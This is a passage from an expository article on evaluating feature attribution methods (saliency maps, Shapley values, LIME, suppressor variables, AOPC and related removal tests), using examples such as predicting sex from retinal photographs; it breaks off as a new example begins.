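# Evaluating Feature Attributions When Humans Have No Intuition for the Correct Answer

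## Feature attributions and why people cannot always check them

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and software draws the scores over the picture as a heat map, also called a saliency map. For a sentence, the features are words or pieces of words. People want attributions because a neural network computes its answer using millions of learned weights, and its output does not include reasons. People usually judge an attribution by looking at it and asking whether it makes sense, which works only if someone knows which features ought to matter.

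Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and found that the networks could tell a patient's sex almost without error. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained another network to do the same, and noted that clinicians know of no distinct retinal features that separate men from women. Poplin's group also made heat maps. Ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction each map belonged to reported that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. A doctor can confirm that the bright patch lies on the optic disc, but has no grounds for preferring the disc to the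 blood vessels as the right place to highlight.

### Six methods on one small model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d importance scores. They point out that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many lists of scores could account for it. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 6 − 2 = 4 for the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. Scores of 6 and −2 add up to 4, but so do 2 and 2, so every method needs its own rule for choosing the scores.

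Most of the rules need a baseline, the value put in place of a feature when a method "removes" it. Common choices are zero, the average over the data, a blurred version of the image, or a mask token in a sentence. With zero as the baseline for both features, the main methods work like this:

- Gradient times input takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature and multiplies it by the feature's value. The slopes are 3 and −2, so the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2.
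- Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to its actual value x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance each feature travelled. In symbols, feature i gets (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the scores are again 6 and −2. The averaging earns its keep in networks whose output has flattened out near the actual input, where the slope alone would be close to zero for a feature that did a great deal.
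- Shapley values come from game theory. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Adding x₁ first takes the output from 0 to 6, and adding it second takes it from −2 to 4, a change of 6 both times. The change for x₂ is −2 in either order. Exact computation needs the output for all 2^d subsets of features, so beyond about twenty features programs rely on approximations.
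- LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features removed, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. Here only four copies are possible, with outputs 4, −2, 6 and 0, and coefficients of 6 and −2 fit all four exactly.
- Occlusion, which people who work on text call leave-one-out, removes one feature and records the fall in output. Without x₁ the output drops from 4 to −2, a fall of 6. Without x₂ it rises from 4 to 6, a fall of −2.
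- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed and keeping the total constant from layer to layer. This model has a single layer, so x₁ receives 6/4 of the output and x₂ receives −2/4 of it: 6 and −2. A project registered with UK Biobank, a British store of health data, plans to use this method on retina networks.

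The methods agree only because the model is simple and the baseline is zero. If the baseline is 1 for both features instead, the output at the baseline is 1, which leaves a difference of 3 to explain. Integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME and occlusion then all give 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₂ already equals its baseline. Gradient times input and relevance propagation have no adjustable baseline in these simple forms, so they still give 6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.

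The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they compare the input with different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies its two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values credit each feature with ½. With the baseline (1, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₂. Occlusion with a zero baseline would give each feature a full 1, since removing either takes the output to zero, and the scores would then add up to twice the output. Deep networks contain many such interactions, so a user who applies several methods to one prediction will normally get different attribution maps.

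### The check by eye and its premise

Users in that position need some way to choose between maps, and they have mostly chosen the one that looks right. Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to a person. It differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately the attribution reflects what the model does, whether or not the model is right.

The simplest check is to show a few examples. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal examples as evidence, and one in five tested the method on users. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a typical case in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. The inventors of contextual decomposition ran it on a restaurant-style review containing the phrase "used to be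 my favorite". They argued that it was better than other methods because only it marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. This matches how a person reads the phrase, but they still needed to show that the network processes it the same way.

Other versions of the check produce a number. In the pointing game, annotators draw a box around the object in each image, and an attribution map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. The final score is the share of hits. For text, annotators mark the words that justify the label, called the "rationale", and the score measures how much the attribution overlaps with them. Such scores are still used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures agreement with human annotation as one of four properties, although it also states that humans cannot assess faithfulness. *Unifying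 VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility as a desirable property because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. Plausibility seems a reasonable goal for communication.

Agreement with a person tests an attribution's faithfulness only if the model uses the features a person would use, an assumption that papers rarely state. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives two examples of how this assumption can fail. A text classifier can reach high accuracy by using grammatical quirks that no annotator would mark. When someone compares a cancer model's attributions with the scientific literature, the model may be performing well by using entirely different signals.

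Checking attribution maps against human annotations still has some merit. Ju and colleagues concede that most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so a match may come from the model's own processing. But it can also come directly from the input, as it does with an edge detector.

### A faithful map rejected, an unfaithful map accepted

An edge detector is a small image filter that marks outlines without using a trained network or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared its output with the maps from several popular attribution methods and found them strikingly similar. The edge detector's output is worthless as an attribution because it would be the same whichever model it was supposed to explain. It still passes for an explanation because people expect a classifier to respond to objects, and objects have outlines. Wang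 and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, add that an edge detector would also do well in the pointing game.

The opposite error, rejecting a faithful map, is harder to demonstrate because one has to know that the map was faithful. Wang and Wang used a linear model that recognises handwritten digits, where each pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. The pixel with the largest contribution always fell inside the box around the digit. They changed the weight on the top left corner pixel, by the same amount for all ten digits, until that pixel had the largest contribution. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, because raising all ten scores equally does not change which is highest, but the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%.

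I̶t̶ would be easy to make too much of this.

The corner pixel raises the score for 7, but it raises the score for every other digit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of 7 over 1. A map that ranks this pixel highest accurately reflects the score for 7 but doesn't help explain why the model chose 7 over 1.

Another experiment in the same paper does not have this weakness. Wang and Wang took VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with its weights still random, and changed each test image, too slightly for people to see, to raise the score of the correct class. The untrained network's accuracy rose from 0.102% to 99.956%, above the 72.230% that a trained VGG-16 reaches on the ordinary images. They then drew maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark important regions. The maps lined up with the objects for the trained network but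 not for the untrained one. Anyone scoring by plausibility would count this against Grad-CAM, but the untrained network was responding to changes people cannot see, so a faithful map of it need not line up with the objects. Nobody established that these maps were faithful, and looking at them could not have shown whether they were.

A strategy can be just as foreign to people when it depends on features they can see. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions and left only the passage and the options. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. An unchanged answer does not prove that the question had not affected the original answer, but an attribution that gave the question's words low scores might well have been accurate for many of these items. Human annotators,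 who need the question, would have marked that attribution wrong.

An attribution map can look odd because the model is odd or because the attribution method is bad, and Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot determine which by visual inspection. A natural-looking map can also mislead, because people stop investigating once they see what they expected. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this explanation confirmation bias and reports it in its own research team, who considered a map good when it marked the words they would have marked and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it did not.

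This bias also affects how people judge the prediction. In the user study *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw explanations tended to believe the model's predictions were correct even when they were wrong. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that people infer that an AI is correct when the map highlights informative areas. It cites a study in which such maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

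### When there is no expectation to match

So far we have assumed that people have an expectation, even if it misleads them. How much they expect varies by task, and this affects what they can still check.

People can do some tasks, such as recognising a face, without being able to say how. They know when the model's answer is wrong, and they can see whether an attribution map highlights the face or the background. But they cannot list the features that should score highest, so they check the map against the outline of the object, which is a much weaker standard. Their skill also interferes with tests of whether explanations help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, object that earlier studies linking correctness to understanding relied on image tasks, where a participant's intuition can make up for a poor explanation. They used artificial time series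 to remove that intuition.

On other tasks, people cannot produce the answer but could verify a feature if somebody proposed one. Identifying sex from retinal photographs is at least partly such a task. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, found that ophthalmologists did no better than chance at it. But once someone suggests that the area around the optic disc is darker in men, anyone can measure the darkness in new photographs and check whether the difference holds up, as it did in this case. A heat map, however, shows only a location, so people have to guess which property of that location matters. And measuring more eyes can confirm that the feature differs between men and women, but it cannot show whether the network relies on that feature.

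*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* draws a comparison with programs that play chess, Go and shogi, which find excellent moves whose rationale is often unclear, so experts have to analyse them afterwards. A strong player who would never have found such a move can at least check it by playing out the position.

The hardest tasks are those where people can neither produce the answer nor recognise the feature when they see it. Korot and colleagues ran their network on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read, and it still did far better than chance. They suspect it relied on tiny variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. The invisible adjustments that Wang and Wang made to their images are certainly features of this kind. Suppose such a signal is spread over thousands of pixels, each of which changes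 the output slightly. A faithful map would be a grey haze, and so would the map from a method that had failed completely. There may be nothing in it for anyone to name or measure. A new measuring technique may make an unrecognisable feature checkable, which would move the task into the previous category, but nobody can count on that in advance.

Models that surpass human experts make both of these situations more common. A model that only matches the experts may use the same features they do. A model that beats them may simply weigh familiar features more consistently than a tired doctor does, in which case an expert's expectations remain a decent guide. But if its advantage comes from features the experts don't know, they have no expectations about the part of the attribution that explains the extra performance.

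The source of the training labels also matters. A network trained on doctors' readings learns to imitate doctors. Poplin and colleagues instead took labels from records of facts such as age, sex and cardiac events in the following five years, which do not limit a network to what a doctor can see. Choosing among attribution methods by plausibility is then harmful, because it favours methods that hide anything unfamiliar. Nauta and colleagues report the same complaint about user studies, which can penalise a method for matching the network's behaviour more closely than it matches people's expectations.

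The remaining options are tests that do not require anyone to know the right attribution beforehand, and tests that the experimenter sets up so that the right attribution is known. Leaving out human intuition does not by itself make either kind reliable. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, see limitations both in comparing attributions with an ideal answer and in checking whether the model is sensitive to the inputs marked as important.

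People can also read too much into a high score. A perfect score in the pointing game shows that the map's top pixel lands on the object, but it shows nothing about the model. Verbal interpretations of maps can be worse, because no result would count against them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of saliency maps for game-playing agents, quotes the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and asks how anyone could show that claim to be false. The useful questions about each test are therefore what a good score would justify believing and what result would have counted against that belief.

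## What it means for an attribution to be correct

When Poplin and colleagues' network predicted sex from retinal photographs, the attribution maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. A reader might take such a map to mean that the network's output depends on those pixels, or that the optic disc itself looks different in men and women. Either claim could be true without the other, so evaluators have to decide which one the map is supposed to support before they test it.

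Model-directed correctness is another name for faithfulness. Data-directed correctness means that high scores go to features that carry information about the prediction target (here, the patient's actual sex).

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most uses of attributions depend on the data-directed kind. Their minimum requirement for this kind is the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if, whenever it gives a single feature a non-zero score (or a statistically significant one, where scores are noisy), that feature is statistically associated with the prediction target. In symbols, if the score eⱼ indicates importance, then the feature xⱼ and the target y are not independent. Two quantities are independent when learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

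The requirement is only that features with nonzero scores be associated with the target. A method may still give zero to associated features, and one that gave zero to every feature would meet the requirement trivially. Failing the requirement therefore counts against a method, but meeting it doesn't show that the scores are right.

### A useful feature that carries no information

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two inputs. Let the target Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ vary independently of Y. An instrument measures Y, but X₂ contaminates the reading, so it returns X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly because (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y.

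Someone who sees only X₁ = −2 cannot tell whether Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, or Y is −1 and X₂ is 1. They can tell once they also know X₂. X₂ alone carries no information about Y, but it helps a model cancel the noise in X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2 and the output is 1. The slope of f is 1 for both features, so gradient times input gives scores of −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. X₂, the useless feature, gets the larger score, and X₁, the only informative feature, gets a negative one, as if it had counted against the right answer. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation all return the same two scores. A user who applied all six methods would find that they agree perfectly, even though they all violate the statistical association property.

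Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The reading is 85 + 0.4C + 40Y plus noise, where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise. If C is 10, healthy patients average 89 and diabetics average 129, so a reading of 129 suggests diabetes. If C is 110, healthy patients average 129, so the same reading suggests no diabetes. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes as C rises, and large breakfasts get negative Shapley values. A careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

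### Changing the input and changing the world

Whether X₂ "matters" depends on what one imagines changing. In the earlier case, X₁ = −2 and X₂ = 3. Overwriting only the second input with 0 changes the output from 1 to −2. But if X₂ itself had been 0 in the world, the instrument would have returned X₁ = 1 − 0 = 1, and the output would still have been 1 + 0 = 1.

Both kinds of change happen in practice. Suppose a diabetic patient with a glucose reading of 129 ate very little (C = 10) but tells the doctor that breakfast was large (C = 110). This changes the model's input but not the patient's blood, and the diagnosis changes to healthy. If the patient had really eaten the large breakfast, glucose would have risen by 40 to 169, the model would have adjusted for the increase, and the diagnosis would still have been diabetes.

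*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) draws this distinction formally by separating an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but an experimenter can set the numbers to anything. All the attribution methods above work on the numbers, so a score of 3 for X₂ correctly describes the effect of overwriting the input with 0. It is wrong as a prediction of what would happen if X₂ changed in the world.

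### The argument against crediting suppressors

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods that attribute importance to suppressors are unreliable for three common purposes: diagnosing faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing interventions.

1. Each of these purposes requires knowing how a highlighted feature relates to the prediction target in the world.
2. Anyone who uses an attribution for such a purpose therefore treats a high score as a sign of, at the least, a statistical association with the target.
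3. Suppressors have no such association, yet many methods give them high scores, even when the model is the best one possible.
4. A high score from one of these methods is therefore no reliable sign of an association, and the method cannot reliably serve the purpose.

The third step is algebra, as the example shows. Any dispute has to be about the first step, and how strong that step is depends on the purpose.

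When attributions are used for discovery, a biologist who reads a high score as a clue to the cause of a disease could spend years studying a gene that only helps the model correct the measurement of another gene.

When an attribution is used to choose an intervention, what counts as correct depends on what the person wants to change. Someone who wants to change the outcome in the world needs more than an association, because treating a symptom doesn't cure the disease it is associated with. Haufe and colleagues therefore call their property necessary but not sufficient. A rejected loan applicant who only wants a different decision from the bank's model needs to know what the model computes, and a suppressor may be a good feature to change.

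Diagnosis is the hardest case. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The attribute might be influencing the decision, or the model might be using it to remove the influence of sex from another input. Suppose X₁ is a test result that reflects ability Y but is shifted by sex, X₂, as in the equation above. If an auditor sees the high score for X₂ and has that input removed, the company is left with a model that returns X₁ = Y − X₂. This output varies with sex, whereas the original model's output was independent of it.

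A similar mistake is possible with watermarks on photographs. If a watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class, a network can use it as a shortcut. But according to *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark that carries no information about the class could also get a high attribution score because it acts as a suppressor. Engineers would then look for a shortcut that the network never learned.

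The auditor and the engineers in these examples need more than a score, but the score may still have been correct. People who want attributions to describe the model can accept all of these examples.

### The case for crediting them

The function f = X₁ + X₂ depends on X₂, so an auditor who ignored that input because its score was zero would miss several ways the system can fail. If the sensor for X₂ sticks at 0, the output in the example becomes −2. If the company buys a better instrument that X₂ no longer contaminates, X₁ becomes equal to Y, and the old model returns 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 1. Anyone who can falsify the recorded value of X₂ can choose the output. None of these risks depends on whether X₂ is associated with Y. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of every feature the model uses.

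Janzing and colleagues give the reverse of the suppressor example, though not in reply to the statistical association property, which had not yet been named. In their example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input, and X₁ and X₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Shapley values need a rule for filling in features not yet added. One rule draws them from their distribution given the features already known (a conditional expectation). Under that rule, learning that X₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because X₁ must then also be 1. X₂ therefore contributes ½ if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which gives it an average score of ¼.

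If the target also equals X₁, this score satisfies the statistical association property, since X₂ predicts the target perfectly. But overwriting X₂ cannot change the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the missing features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values (a marginal expectation), which gives X₂ a score of zero. In their experiments on linear models, the marginal version came closer to each feature's weight times its distance from the average. That result was close to guaranteed, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model equals that product, so their argument depends on the example rather than the experiments.

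Claims about the model have another advantage when human knowledge is limited. Working out how overwriting an input changes the output requires only the model and some data. Janzing and colleagues point out that this requires no assumptions about how the true features cause one another. Claims about the world do need such assumptions, and on an unfamiliar task nobody may know enough to make them.

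In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the use, and they ran one experiment in support of each. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they selected the features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones. In the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Conditional Shapley values ranked more of the 40 near the top, because they share credit among correlated genes, including those the fitted model had left out.

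Each experiment's result depends on how it defines a correct attribution. The lending test measured the model's prediction, not borrowers' actual likelihood of repaying. The gene test scored attributions on whether they found true causes, regardless of what the model used. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that neither version is right in general, though they add that being true to the model suits most applications. Conditional Shapley values still don't solve the suppressor problem. In the example with X₁ = Y − X₂, learning X₂ first leaves the expected output unchanged, but learning it after X₁ reveals Y, so X₂ still gets credit.

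### Which methods credit suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives formulas for a range of methods on a noisier version of the problem. One feature contains the class, 1 or −1, plus noise. The other, the suppressor, contains only noise correlated with the noise in the first. The best possible classifier is linear and puts weight on both features. With one choice of settings, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would not avoid the error.

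Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, standard layer-wise relevance propagation, and both marginal and conditional Shapley values all assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled across examples, does too. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, also change the suppressor. Removal tests do not reveal the problem, because deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse, which appears to confirm its high score.

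A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use statistics of the training data. The simplest is the linear activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with f = Y, the covariance is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature's value across the data, and also gives X₂ zero.

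The activation pattern achieves this result, but its scores are the same for every input, so they cannot explain why one patient's prediction differs from another's. And because f equals Y here, one could get the same scores without a model by computing the covariance with Y directly.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes lay in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class lay in the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers and measured how often each method ranked a pixel that carried signal above one that did not. A score of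 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while the activation pattern and FIRM scored close to 1. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal.

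Two of the most successful methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, extend the activation pattern to neural networks and produce a separate map for each image. But each map barely resembled its image and looked much like the average over the dataset. The researchers suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

Linear classifiers are a special case, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) moved to neural networks and harder problems in *XAI-TRIS*. They tested sixteen methods on 64-by-64-pixel images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. In some datasets they smoothed the noise, which correlated background pixels with the pixels under the shapes and meant they could act as suppressors. This lowered the methods' scores in most cases. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but less well on most of the others. When the shapes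 could move and rotate over a smoothed background, a simple edge filter beat nearly every method.

The drop is consistent with the suppressor explanation but does not prove it, since the researchers also adjusted the signal strength for each background. More importantly, their measure of success is data-directed. If a network used the background to cancel noise, a faithful map would have highlighted the background and scored lower for it. Conversely, the edge filter scored well without using any network. The simulations are good evidence that popular methods highlight features unrelated to the target, but they do not establish how accurately those methods describe the model.

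### Where a test of association falls short

The statistical association property applies to each feature separately, so it misses information that exists only in combinations of features. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let Y = X₁ × X₂. Neither feature is associated with Y by itself, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features an attribution of zero. Martin and Haufe use a similar product to argue that looking at single features is not enough, although they state it for the values 0 and 1, where each feature is associated with the product. Clark and colleagues include a problem of the same kind, in which the class depends on whether two shapes have matching signs. They count both shapes as important, so their standard for this problem is broader than the statistical association property.

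This weakens the claim that the property is necessary for discovery. Haufe and colleagues themselves give unknown interactions between genes as an example of what researchers hope to discover, but a method that strictly satisfied the property would miss any interaction in which no gene is informative on its own.

Statistics also cannot always separate an interaction from a suppressor. Suppose instead that Y and X₂ are independent and that X₁ = Y × X₂. This produces the same four combinations of values, equally often, as Y = X₁ × X₂. If Y = X₁ × X₂, the two features jointly cause Y, and changing X₂ would change Y. If X₁ = Y × X₂, X₂ only distorts the measurement X₁, and changing X₂ would not affect Y. Passively collected data on these three quantities cannot distinguish the two cases, however much is collected.

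The property also doesn't depend on the sign of a score. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but it gets negative Shapley values when blood sugar measurements are included. Because the feature is associated with diabetes, the score satisfies the property even though its sign is the opposite of the association's.

Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of Shapley values to deal with these problems. In their setting, ordinary Shapley values measure how much a feature improves the prediction of Y when certain other features have been observed. The causal version measures that improvement when those other features have been set by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose to 129 would break its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast would give no information about the diagnosis and its score becomes zero. Glucose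 keeps its credit, including the credit for being more informative once breakfast is known. In the product example, where the features cause Y, both features keep their credit.

The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that drawing one often takes expert knowledge, and that the approach does not apply directly to images, where a given pixel shows different things in different pictures. The approach is therefore hardest to use on tasks where people have no idea which features should matter.

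### When nobody can spot the irrelevant feature

The breakfast example is harmless because everybody knows that one large breakfast does not prevent diabetes. Martin and Haufe point out that this knowledge comes from outside the data. A reader who has it can look for another explanation of the negative score.

People who know the subject can still draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution. Wilming and colleagues note that a doctor who sees a high score on a variable known to be unrelated to the disease may decide that the model is untrustworthy, even though it is using that variable sensibly. The doctor has still noticed something that needs explaining.

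Suppose a network predicts sex from retinal photographs. The brightness of one patch reflects only the camera's exposure, and the network uses it to correct the brightness of another patch that does differ between men and women. A faithful map would highlight both patches. An ophthalmologist who knows of no sex difference in either patch has no reason to doubt one more than the other, and may report two new markers of sex where there is one. Repeating the analysis would not expose the mistake. Haufe and colleagues observe that a suppressor, such as the exposure patch, has a stable relation to the informative feature, so a method may highlight it consistently, and people can take that consistency as confirmation. Experts may then adapt their judgement to the map, which leaves even fewer people able to object.

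People can partly check an attribution without any intuition by comparing the brightness of each patch in men and women, as they did with the darkness around the optic disc. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the target in the data. Such a feature is a reasonable candidate for further study, though it may still be a symptom or a coincidence of the dataset. A feature that only the attribution method highlights could be a suppressor, part of an interaction, or an error by the method. Overwriting a feature in the input can show whether the model depends on it at all. To find out what role the feature plays in the world, somebody has to change it there, for example by photographing the same eye at several exposures.

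## Measuring an attribution by removing inputs

A removal test checks a whole attribution by overwriting features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and recording the model's output after each step. If the top-ranked features are the ones the model relies on, the output falls quickly at first and then levels off. If it falls no faster than it does for features picked at random, the test gives no reason to trust the ranking.

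The test doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which features should matter, so it is attractive for tasks such as telling a person's sex from a retinal image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that leaving human judgment out also makes the test fairer to the network, which may recognise a car partly from the road. The test measures only the attribution's faithfulness to the network.

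### From flipped pixels to AOPC

Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced an early version of the test, pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a network on handwritten digits, coding white as −1 and black as 1, and scored the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which swaps black and white. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the output for the correct digit dropped fast, and the network soon classified the image as another digit. When they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero, the output dropped much more slowly.

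Some of the highest scores were on blank pixels. A 3 differs from an 8 in the blank space on its left, and flipping the high-scoring blank pixels turned 3s into 8s. Bach and colleagues therefore chose not to compare their maps with the outlines of the digits.

Flipping works on digits because nearly every pixel is black or white. Photographs have no such natural opposite: a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, instead filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, one square at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image. They then condensed each curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in output over all the steps. Its usual form today is:

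AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ [f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the original input, and f(x) is the model's output for it, often the probability of the class it predicted. N is the number of removal steps, x₍ᵢ₎ is the input after the first i steps, and Σ adds up the falls in output for steps 1 to N. A higher AOPC means the output falls faster. Samek and colleagues also counted a step 0, before anything is removed, and divided by N + 1, which gives lower numbers. With four steps, for example, an AOPC of 0.75 becomes 0.60. Both versions are common, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses.

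The researchers ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, comparing three attribution methods with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which one of the researchers, Bach, had helped invent, had the highest AOPC on all three. Maps based on plain gradients did worse than the random order on one collection, SUN397. The researchers attribute this to the network having been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients unreliable on these unfamiliar images. Without the random order for comparison, the AOPC of the gradient maps would not have revealed the problem. Squares of random pixels are also unfamiliar to a network, so some of any fall in its score may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from lost information.

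### Versions for images and for text

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the same kind of curve and report the area under it, which they call the deletion score. A lower score means a better attribution. With the same steps and baseline, the deletion score for an input equals f(x) minus its AOPC, so the two metrics rank attributions identically.

Their second measure, insertion, starts from an image with everything removed and puts pixels back, highest-scoring first. A good attribution makes the output rise early, so a larger area under the output curve is better.

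The two measures use different baselines. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the classifier might label an oval patch of restored pixels as a balloon.

*RISE* tested its own attribution method, also called RISE, which feeds the network thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the output was high. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The paper did not report scores for a random pixel order, so it is hard to judge how much a gap of 0.015 in deletion matters. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the two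 measures also favor different kinds of map, with sharp maps doing better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a pair of measures:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the tester removes the highest-ranked words. Higher is better. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them.
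- Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the highest-ranked words and removes the rest. Lower is better, because a small fall means that those words were nearly enough for the prediction.

Both depend on how many words count as "highest-ranked". DeYoung and colleagues therefore computed each one for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averaged the results, which gives an AOPC version of both. They compared three sources of scores with random scores: gradients, LIME and attention weights, which are the numbers some networks use to decide how much of each word to pass on. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the words that human annotators had marked. On movie reviews, they got these results:

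| Source of scores | Agreement with annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights ranked first on plausibility and LIME ranked last, but comprehensiveness reversed that order. The two measures don't always conflict. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored highest on both. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores.

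### Perfect attributions with different scores

A comprehensiveness of 0.187 beats 0.058, but is it good? Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the answer depends on the model as well as the attribution. Their first example is a linear model with four features:

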